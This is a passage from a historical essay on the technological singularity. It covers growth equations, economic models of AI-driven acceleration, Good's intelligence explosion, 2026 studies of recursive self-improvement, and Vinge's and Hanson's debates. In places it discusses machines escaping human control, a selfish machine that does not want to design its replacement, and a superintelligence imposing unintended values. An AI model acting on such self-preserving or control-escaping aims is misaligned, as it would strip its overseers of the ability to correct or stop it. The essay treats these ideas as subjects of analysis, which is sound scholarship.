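To choose R, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand of these machines, enough to match the whole community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. After forty years of repeated halving, the price would be 100 million. Spending ten million a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, and he put the "infinity point" about 11 years later. The starting point also required a machine with human problem-solving ability, and he allowed 1 to 50 years just to develop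 the general theory behind it.

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". The assumption he trusted least was that prices would keep falling. Past declines had depended on radically new inventions (vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits), and only faith supported the expectation of further inventions not yet in sight. He claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

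That claim is only slightly weaker than predicting the infinity itself, because in his equations c reaches 100 only about six weeks earlier. By then a dollar buys almost 9,000 times as much computing as at the start, and the price is halving every two weeks. A factory that takes a year to build could not keep up with that pace. The equations would therefore have to stay accurate well into the range where he expected them to fail. A hundredfold increase, if it came at all, would probably take longer than 11 years.

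Yudkowsky made a similar argument without the calculus in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of thinking to double it. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, their thinking speeds up too. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take a total of four years. He assumed that each doubling requires the same amount of thought and that only thought takes time.

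The finite date depends on the second assumption. If each doubling also includes one month of manufacturing that no amount of thinking can shorten, the intervals shrink towards one month but never go below it. Their sum then has no limit, so there is no date on which growth becomes infinite. Growth would still be astonishing, but it would be ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of one month.

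*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) reduced the argument to two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. Each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, so V = e^W. When a constant number of unassisted people do the research, knowledge grows steadily, W = t, and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power). When computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and dW/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V², which is the doomsday equation with computer speed in place of population.

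Hal Finney, a programmer, objected that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because diminishing returns would set in and large numbers of computers would be hard to coordinate. But diminishing returns may only delay the result. Suppose doubling the computing power V less than doubles the rate at which knowledge W grows, so that dW/dt = V^p with p below 1. The equation for V becomes dV/dt = V^(1+p), and by Moravec's later formula V becomes infinite at t = 1/p instead of t = 1, which is ten times later if p = 0.1.

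Moravec's other assumption, V = e^W, is more vulnerable. It means that each new piece of knowledge improves computers by the same percentage, however good they already are. If speed grew only in proportion to knowledge, so that V = W, research with p below 1 would give dW/dt = W^p, which is slower than exponential growth and has no singularity. Whether Moravec's model has a singularity therefore depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last.

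### Economists and the same equation

Finney's objection survives in a 1999 message headed *Re: Hans Moravec* on the Extropians mailing list, where technology enthusiasts discussed the future. The message added a more serious complaint, that exercises like Moravec's were attempts to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

By then, economists had begun to ask the question too. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Robin Hanson (1998) used "singularity" to mean a period of extremely rapid growth, which need not become infinite. He noted that over the last few centuries population had doubled about every 70 years and consumption per person about every 35, while computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. He asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. This is harder to achieve than fast computers,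 because most of what an economy produces is not computation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished explosions in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date from those in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Suppose machines do all the work of making goods. Output is then AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If A rises exponentially, so does the economy's growth rate, and output grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

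Growth can become infinite on a finite date if machines also do the research. If the stock of machines grows in step with the level of technology, A, the rate of discovery is proportional to A^(1+φ), where φ is positive when past discoveries make new ones easier and negative when they make them harder. A positive φ gives Moravec's equation and a finite date. If φ is zero or negative, this simple version has no such date. If an economy needs several kinds of work at once and machines cannot speed up one of them, that bottleneck limits the growth of the rest.

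William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, tested the question statistically in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model, if information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour, then cheaper computing should make information a growing share of the economy, and growth should accelerate. He looked in economic data for signs of this, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

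His data predate the large AI investments of the mid-2020s, and tests of this kind are better at ruling out a near date than a distant one. In the 64-year example above, the quantity grows by 0.8 per cent a year at the start and by only 1.6 per cent in year 64, halfway to the date when it becomes infinite. Someone who measured growth that year would have found little reason for alarm, even though the equation held perfectly.

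David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied von Foerster's method to the world's economic output instead of its population. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and added random shocks, so that output could rise above the curve or fall below it. In the model's projections, output was practically certain to become infinite, with 2047 as the median year. But output in recent decades had grown more slowly than the model predicted, much as population had begun to grow more slowly than von Foerster's model predicted a few years after 1960. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that growth at a steady few per cent a year may be less stable than it looks.

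### Choosing what to plot

The sequence from population to computing to economic output looks suspicious. Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology and the future, described the pattern in a 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity. People first watched the population explosion, he said, and when that slowed they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He had made a similar extrapolation with his son, working out how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko thought people naturally pay most attention to quantities that "are just about to peak", because those are the hottest trends of the moment. Each time, the whole of history looks like a preparation for that quantity's explosion.

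A quantity that follows an S-curve grows fastest in the middle, so people who choose the most impressive curve tend to choose one that is already much of the way to its limit. Von Foerster's paper fits this pattern well, since it appeared about six years before population growth began to slow, when the upward trend had never looked stronger.

Still, the objection is about how people choose their curves, and it can't show that any particular curve is about to flatten. Population growth accelerated for some 12,000 years before it stopped accelerating, and anyone who made Chislenko's point in 1700 would have been wrong for more than 250 years. The doomsday formula also failed because people decided to have fewer children, and households make no comparable decision about computers. Governments and companies could decide to build fewer computers, but the history of birth rates is little help in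 predicting that.

Another contributor to the 1998 discussion remarked that adding a simple resistive term, which slows growth as N rises, removes any singularity. In the 64-year example, such a term could multiply the growth rate by (1 − N/100), which caps N at 100 times its starting value. The original curve reaches 10 after 115 years, and the capped curve after 118. An observer in year 118 with ordinary historical data could hardly tell the curves apart, even though the original should become infinite ten years later and the capped curve can never pass 100.

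In their discussion of agriculture, Lehman and colleagues describe a finite-time singularity as a date before which some limit is guaranteed to stop the growth. On this reading, von Foerster's formula correctly implied that something had to change before 13 November 2026, but not whether the change would be famine, crowding, a peoplo-stat or smaller families. The formula has no real value for later dates, because it would then raise a negative number to the power 0.99.

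## Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the best-known account of machines that improve machines, the idea Solomonoff and Moravec later put into equations. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

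### The 1965 paper

This argument takes up only a few lines of a 58-page paper, which is mostly about the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that ideas correspond to assemblies of nerve cells that excite one another, and Good modified this theory to explain how a brain or a machine could represent meaning. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Electronic components might pulse a million times faster than neurons, but he still expected the machine to need a great many working in parallel. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

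The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" and then turns to how to design one. James Barrat, in a book excerpt published by Gizmodo, connects the sentence with the dangers of the time, such as the arms race, pollution and war. Good (1962) had described his hopes more fully in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Work on medicine and other pressing problems would "make giant strides every month", and the machines could offer useful political and economic advice. He added that this advice would be needed because the machines would themselves have caused overpopulation, by ending disease, and unemployment, as efficient robots took over the work. Good later changed his mind, and in a 1998 autobiographical note, which Barrat quotes in his book, he suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction",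 because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because people would depend on the machine itself to learn how to control it. Many quotations omit the condition, including those in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on a page of Good's sayings at organism.earth, and in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which all end just before it.

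Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and that it would transform society in an unimaginable way. Three years earlier, he had guessed 1978, and both forecasts failed. The paper's famous passages describe an explosion and do not contain the word "singularity". History of Information credits Good with originating the concept of the technological singularity, but that credit can only be for the idea of runaway machine intelligence.

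### Earlier versions of the idea

In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines and concluded that people were creating their own successors. In Butler's account, people still made the improvements, but in John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design better machines. In 1951, Turing warned that machines might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, the human species should feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to a text Good wrote in 1959.

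That text is a research report for IBM on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. He wrote in it that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought people would no longer have to work, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good therefore worried about control from the start. The idea may be older, since his 1962 essay refers readers to his 1951 contribution to a statistics journal.

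Ulam attributed the break to accelerating technology, while Good attributed it to intelligence designing the machines that will do the next round of designing. Good explained in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science. But fast growth alone is not an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's example is an economic model by Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human brains and the world economy doubles every few months, yet nobody is more intelligent than the people alive today.

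### Does the explosion follow?

Good's argument has four steps:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore, there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good defended the first step against B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that for perhaps twice the cost the machine would be ultraintelligent. The 1962 essay describes a similar sequence, in which the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with the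 intelligence of the baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, he saw the main hope in specially bred men and women.

The first ultraintelligent machine would be better at design than the people who designed it, so it could improve on their work if a better machine is possible. It would also have to be willing to do so. Good considered a selfish machine that did not wish to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

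Machines that design better machines will not necessarily produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine has a design ability of 100. It designs a machine of 110, which designs one of 115, which designs one of 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. An explosion requires the gains to stay large as the machines improve, an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers later called the "proportionality thesis". An editorial note printed after Good's 1962 essay had already suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Designing a better mind could be one of these problems.

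### When improvements get harder

The outcome also depends on how long each improvement takes. Suppose a group of researchers, human or artificial, needs one year to double its ability. It then works twice as fast, so how long the next doubling takes depends on how much more work it requires.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
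|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | Growth slows down. After 15 years, ability is 16 times its starting value. |
| Twice as much | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Growth is exponential. After 15 years, ability is about 33,000 times its starting value. |
| 1.5 times as much | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 … | Infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. |
| The same | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 … | Infinitely many doublings fit into 2 years. |

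The same loop can thus fizzle, grow steadily or explode. It explodes even when each improvement takes half again as much work as the last, because the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty. An objector therefore has to show that difficulty rises at least as fast as ability. The infinities in the table also depend on the assumption, also made in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, that only thinking takes time.

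### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's version of the argument, Hanson criticised the assumption that an engineer trying to make itself 1 per cent smarter would find the task equally hard however smart it had become. He expected the task to get harder, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the productivity value of more schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had also become harder.

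Hanson also pointed out that a one-time gain in ability does not raise the rate of growth. Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a year, and a new thinking machine makes it 50 per cent more productive overnight. The economy gains nearly 14 years' worth of growth at once, but afterwards it still grows by 3 per cent a year. Hanson allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but that process would have been going on for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect growth faster than the historical trend.

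Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that the historical record covers only people who could not use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms, though they reinvested those gains in many other things. An artificial intelligence, he argued, could do all of this to itself. He described the open question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

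Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on the delay in each cycle as well as on how much each cycle returns. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the delay is short because the machine rewrites its own software or obtains more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

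On this view, Hanson's one-time gain is only the first of a series if the machine can use it to achieve another, so the dispute is about how large the next gain would be. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to produce. He himself called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". His reply weakens Hanson's inference from the past, but it leaves both sides with only indirect evidence. Yudkowsky also set out the case for a fizzle. In many computing tasks, a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. If the same is true of intelligence, millions of artificial von Neumanns might accomplish only a little more than one, and people would have no economic reason to build them.

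### The loop in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using their systems in research to develop the next ones, so economists could begin to quantify the feedback loop. Good's phrase is still in use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites his paper, Turing's 1951 lecture, and recent studies of whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process.

The intelligence explosion is now more often called recursive self-improvement, a term that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tentatively trace to Yudkowsky in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of these economists describe the confusion over its meaning in a note published by METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems. Some people use the term whenever a model's abilities contribute to its improvement, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential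 or fully autonomous. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and object that it might not if ideas become harder to find or one stage of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

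Their test multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

- The return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research.
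- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on ability is about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and take the exponential of that score.
- The effect of ability on research effort is almost unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

This means one extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would have taken roughly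 a tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion depends on the inputs. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4 per cent a point. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If nothing else in the formula changes, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and some inputs have been growing very fast. OpenAI, another AI company, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

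An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half, and further progress depends on improving the other. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could have the same effect. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that similar friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding AI agents to a problem also adds loss and repetition.

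*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a more dramatic result by simulating what would happen after automation. In its simple simulation, software research is fully automated, along with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. This is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak at present, since research in 2026 still depends on people. The simulation also includes a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if tasks are automated fast enough.

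Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but a machine only has to be good at improving AI to set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which feed back into AI research, from the broad abilities on which the rest of the economy depends. They consider an acceleration in narrow abilities more likely in the near term. It might solve old problems in mathematics while progress in less self-contained fields remained slow.

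## Vinge and the arrival of superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument that machines more intelligent than people would create still better ones. He added that people living before such machines cannot foresee the world after them, a claim he came to as a writer of fiction.

### Stories nobody could write

Vinge wrote "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out in detail what technology will make possible. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) already included a direct link between a brain and a computer. In the 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled thinking on the 1982 panel that the creative impetus would stop coming from people very soon after someone achieved human-level machine intelligence, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

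The panel was probably part of the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Vinge mentioned in 1998 that someone in the audience "at AAAI-82" thought one version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

The *Omni* column followed in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it his first attempt at writing about the Singularity in print. In about 900 words, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "an intellectual transition" as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. He thought this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear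 war in between to keep the world intelligible.

The war solves a technical problem for the author. Science-fiction writers commonly extend a trend and imagine people living with the result. A writer in 1983 could extend rocketry to the year 2300 and put a human crew on a starship. But computers would also have improved for three centuries, and a human captain would probably no longer be in charge. The writer could ignore the computers, which would be unrealistic, or find a reason why they had stopped improving, such as a war.

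Vinge tried other solutions in his novels. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people emerge from fields that stop time to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century. They argue about whether the others died out or became something greater. The reader sees the world before the Singularity and the empty planet long afterwards, but never the event. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones with different limits on intelligence. In the "Slow Zone", technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on the late twentieth century as an era of failed dreams.

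A novelist's difficulty is only weak evidence about the future, since it may just show the limits of one person's imagination. Vinge's more specific reason was that an author would have to be as intelligent as a character to work out what that character would do. Writers of detective stories partly get round this by choosing the murderer before they write the clues, so their detective can solve in a moment a puzzle that took months to construct. Vinge thought writers couldn't do the same for a superhuman civilisation, because nobody knew the outcome.

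### The NASA paper of 1993

Vinge presented the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge listed four ways in which this might happen:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
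- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, and thought they were very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans the hardest problems of development are already solved. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the highest score on any written intelligence test. He suggested admitting teams of people and computers to chess tournaments. He also thought the internet was advancing fastest and might lead to the Singularity before anything else.

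Vinge counted the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, but the routes are not independent. By his own account, the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and in a version reprinted in 2013 he added that the biological route did too, although indirectly. A halt in hardware progress would therefore hold back all four at once. If each route had an even chance of failing, all four would fail more often than the one time in sixteen expected of independent routes.

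Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades, for which he cited Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988).

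Participants at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain's raw power. Most agreed with Moravec that it would take ten to forty years, which put the date between 2002 and 2032, almost the same window as Vinge's. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, a gap that would close in about twenty years if computing power doubled every two years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion and would take about 66 years to close at the same rate, until 2058.

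For that last case, Vinge described what failure would look like. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. The speed of individual processors did stall around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power has kept rising. His window has four years left.

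### Two essences

In his 1993 paper, Vinge distinguished his meaning from von Neumann's. He thought the conversation Ulam recalled was about ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman intelligence, he expected accelerating technology to lead to a comfortable standstill, with a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He took this picture from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would end.

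This is a clear move from quantity to quality. But later in the same paper, Vinge called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity instead. Superhuman intelligence could exist without a runaway, since a machine might be more intelligent than any person and yet find the next improvement too difficult. Vinge seems not to have noticed that he had given the Singularity two essences, probably because he was sure that superhuman minds would cause the runaway.

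Vinge's argument for this was about speed. Natural selection tests changes by whether animals live or die. People can simulate "what if" questions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines would run such simulations much faster still. Vinge concluded that the new era would be as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He did not say how large a difference in speed would amount to a difference in kind.

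Vinge described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as an "exponential runaway" beyond control, perhaps happening in the blink of an eye. Developments once expected in a million years would probably come in the next century. The word "exponential" fits only loosely, because he expected each generation of minds to create the next "on a still-shorter time scale". If each interval is half the last, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. But Vinge's wording also fits intervals of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, whose total eventually exceeds any limit.

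Vinge also looked for measurable signs that the Singularity was approaching. He expected automation to replace increasingly high-level work, and ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 this seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might simply be losing his imagination with age. He compared the approach of the Singularity to the shock that forms in a flowing gas as it passes a critical speed. Adams had made a very similar comparison in 1909.

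Vinge saw no way to prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or artistic advantage. A law against such an advance would only ensure that someone else made it first. He also thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his argument. Vinge wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

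### Hanson's debate

By 1998, people had discussed the Singularity in thousands of conversations, but few of these stayed on one point for long. Hanson tried to remedy this in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* by limiting a debate to Vinge's version. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, including Hanson himself. Good and Stent were invited but did not take part. Vinge answered each comment, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Eight of the contributors are credited as authors in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), the version published in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

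The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- Verticality means that technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence means that technology produces minds greater than human.
- Unpredictability means that nobody beforehand can know what the world afterwards will be like.

Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but that it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could predict much of what followed, one could say either that no singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge was partly wrong about it. Bostrom admitted that the question was purely verbal, but thought that answering it would stop people talking past one another.

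Broderick's comment also reported how Anders Sandberg divided the meanings of "singularity". In Sandberg's "transcension", people turn into something completely different and unknowable, for example by moving their minds into computers. His "inflexion point" is the place on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth starts to slow. His "prediction horizon", or wall, is the date after which events become too strange for people to predict or understand.

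Sandberg's inflexion point and Bostrom's verticality could describe the same moment, since progress on an S-shaped curve is fastest just before it starts to slow. The mathematics of the curve doesn't break down at that point, and no new kind of mind has to appear.

Vinge answered part of Bostrom's question in his replies. He described verticality as only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom, would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence, because design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. He therefore did not consider very fast progress enough for a singularity. He told several contributors that he had never meant anything would become infinite, and said the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

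By then he also explained the word more modestly. He had in mind the singularities of general relativity, where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". This explanation left room for a better model, whereas in 1983 he had called the same place impenetrable, which implied that nobody could ever see into it.

Hanson was not satisfied, because the claim about timing had been the startling part. He noted that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might exist in a billion years and that their world is hard to imagine now. Vinge, however, thought the machines would arrive within decades and transform the world a few years later. Hanson took the argument about simulations to mean that faster processors produce faster progress, and objected that this does not fit the history of growth. Progress had sped up enormously over the last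 hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and processors became vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Hal Finney defended Vinge in one of fifteen posts collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He suggested that computers might make no visible difference until they were powerful enough to run simulations larger and more realistic than anything a person can imagine. This would explain Hanson's second observation. It also makes the claim hard to test in advance, because the absence of acceleration would count against it only after computers passed that threshold, which Finney did not specify.

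### What people could still predict

The contributors disagreed with Vinge most often about whether anyone could know what superhumans would do. This surprised him because, in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that machines could equal human intelligence.

Bostrom objected that unpredictability is a very strong claim. It means that people cannot learn more about the world after the singularity than the little they know now. If that were true, people would have no reason to try to make the event turn out well, because they could not tell which actions would help. Vinge's own paper is open to this objection. He had compared the Singularity to an avalanche that a small push can start, and argued that people were free to set the initial conditions. That freedom is useful only if people have some idea of what those conditions will lead to.

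Bostrom also made predictions, some of which Yampolskiy later quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). A superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. Most importantly, the builders of the first superintelligence could influence its values, which it would have the power to impose on the world. Anyone who knew the builders' values would therefore know something about the final state of the world, even if they couldn't foresee the steps leading to it.

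This last prediction assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom recognised that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with other values. He wrote that nothing rules out one whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build it. If a mistake did produce such a machine, only someone who had noticed the mistake could predict what the machine would do.

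Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". An event is predictable to some extent whenever its possible outcomes are not all equally likely. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Eliminating some possibilities is therefore enough to know something about the future. If four outcomes are equally likely and physics excludes two, the chance of guessing correctly rises from a quarter to a half.

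Physics and computer science rule some things out even for a superintelligence. Under relativity, for example, communication faster than light looks impossible. In 1982, two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology from existing theories. Nielsen conceded that these limits were arguably not the most interesting ones. Nobody can predict from them what laws or markets a superhuman society would have, and forecasters do badly on such questions even for human societies.

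Vinge liked to say that superhumans would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have language and can reason abstractly about many kinds of minds, so they should be able to understand at least the outline of a more capable one. Groups can also understand and manage things too complex for any individual. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, with no sharp cutoff. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Many of Vinge's fans even rebuked others for attempting such analysis, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

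An insect probably understands nothing, Finney wrote, but its instincts contain a rough model of the world that also covers people. Butterflies flee from large animals, including children with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might likewise predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that matter to them. But a butterfly's instincts don't warn it that someone plans to build houses on its meadow, which matters more to its survival than the net.

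Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In this view, the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, while its unconscious part coordinated vast amounts of information. To an observer, the superhuman would look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

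Later work distinguishes between predicting a superintelligence's actions and predicting their outcome. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the decisions of a more intelligent system. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent as the system, contradicting the assumption that it is more intelligent. This proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and it rules out only complete and exact prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often foresee the result. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. On this view, the strong claim is true of a superintelligence's individual actions, but false of outcomes when people know its goals.

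### How much of the 1983 claim survived

During the debate, Vinge summarized his position in two points. Superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The table compares this position with his earlier writing, using Bostrom's three names.

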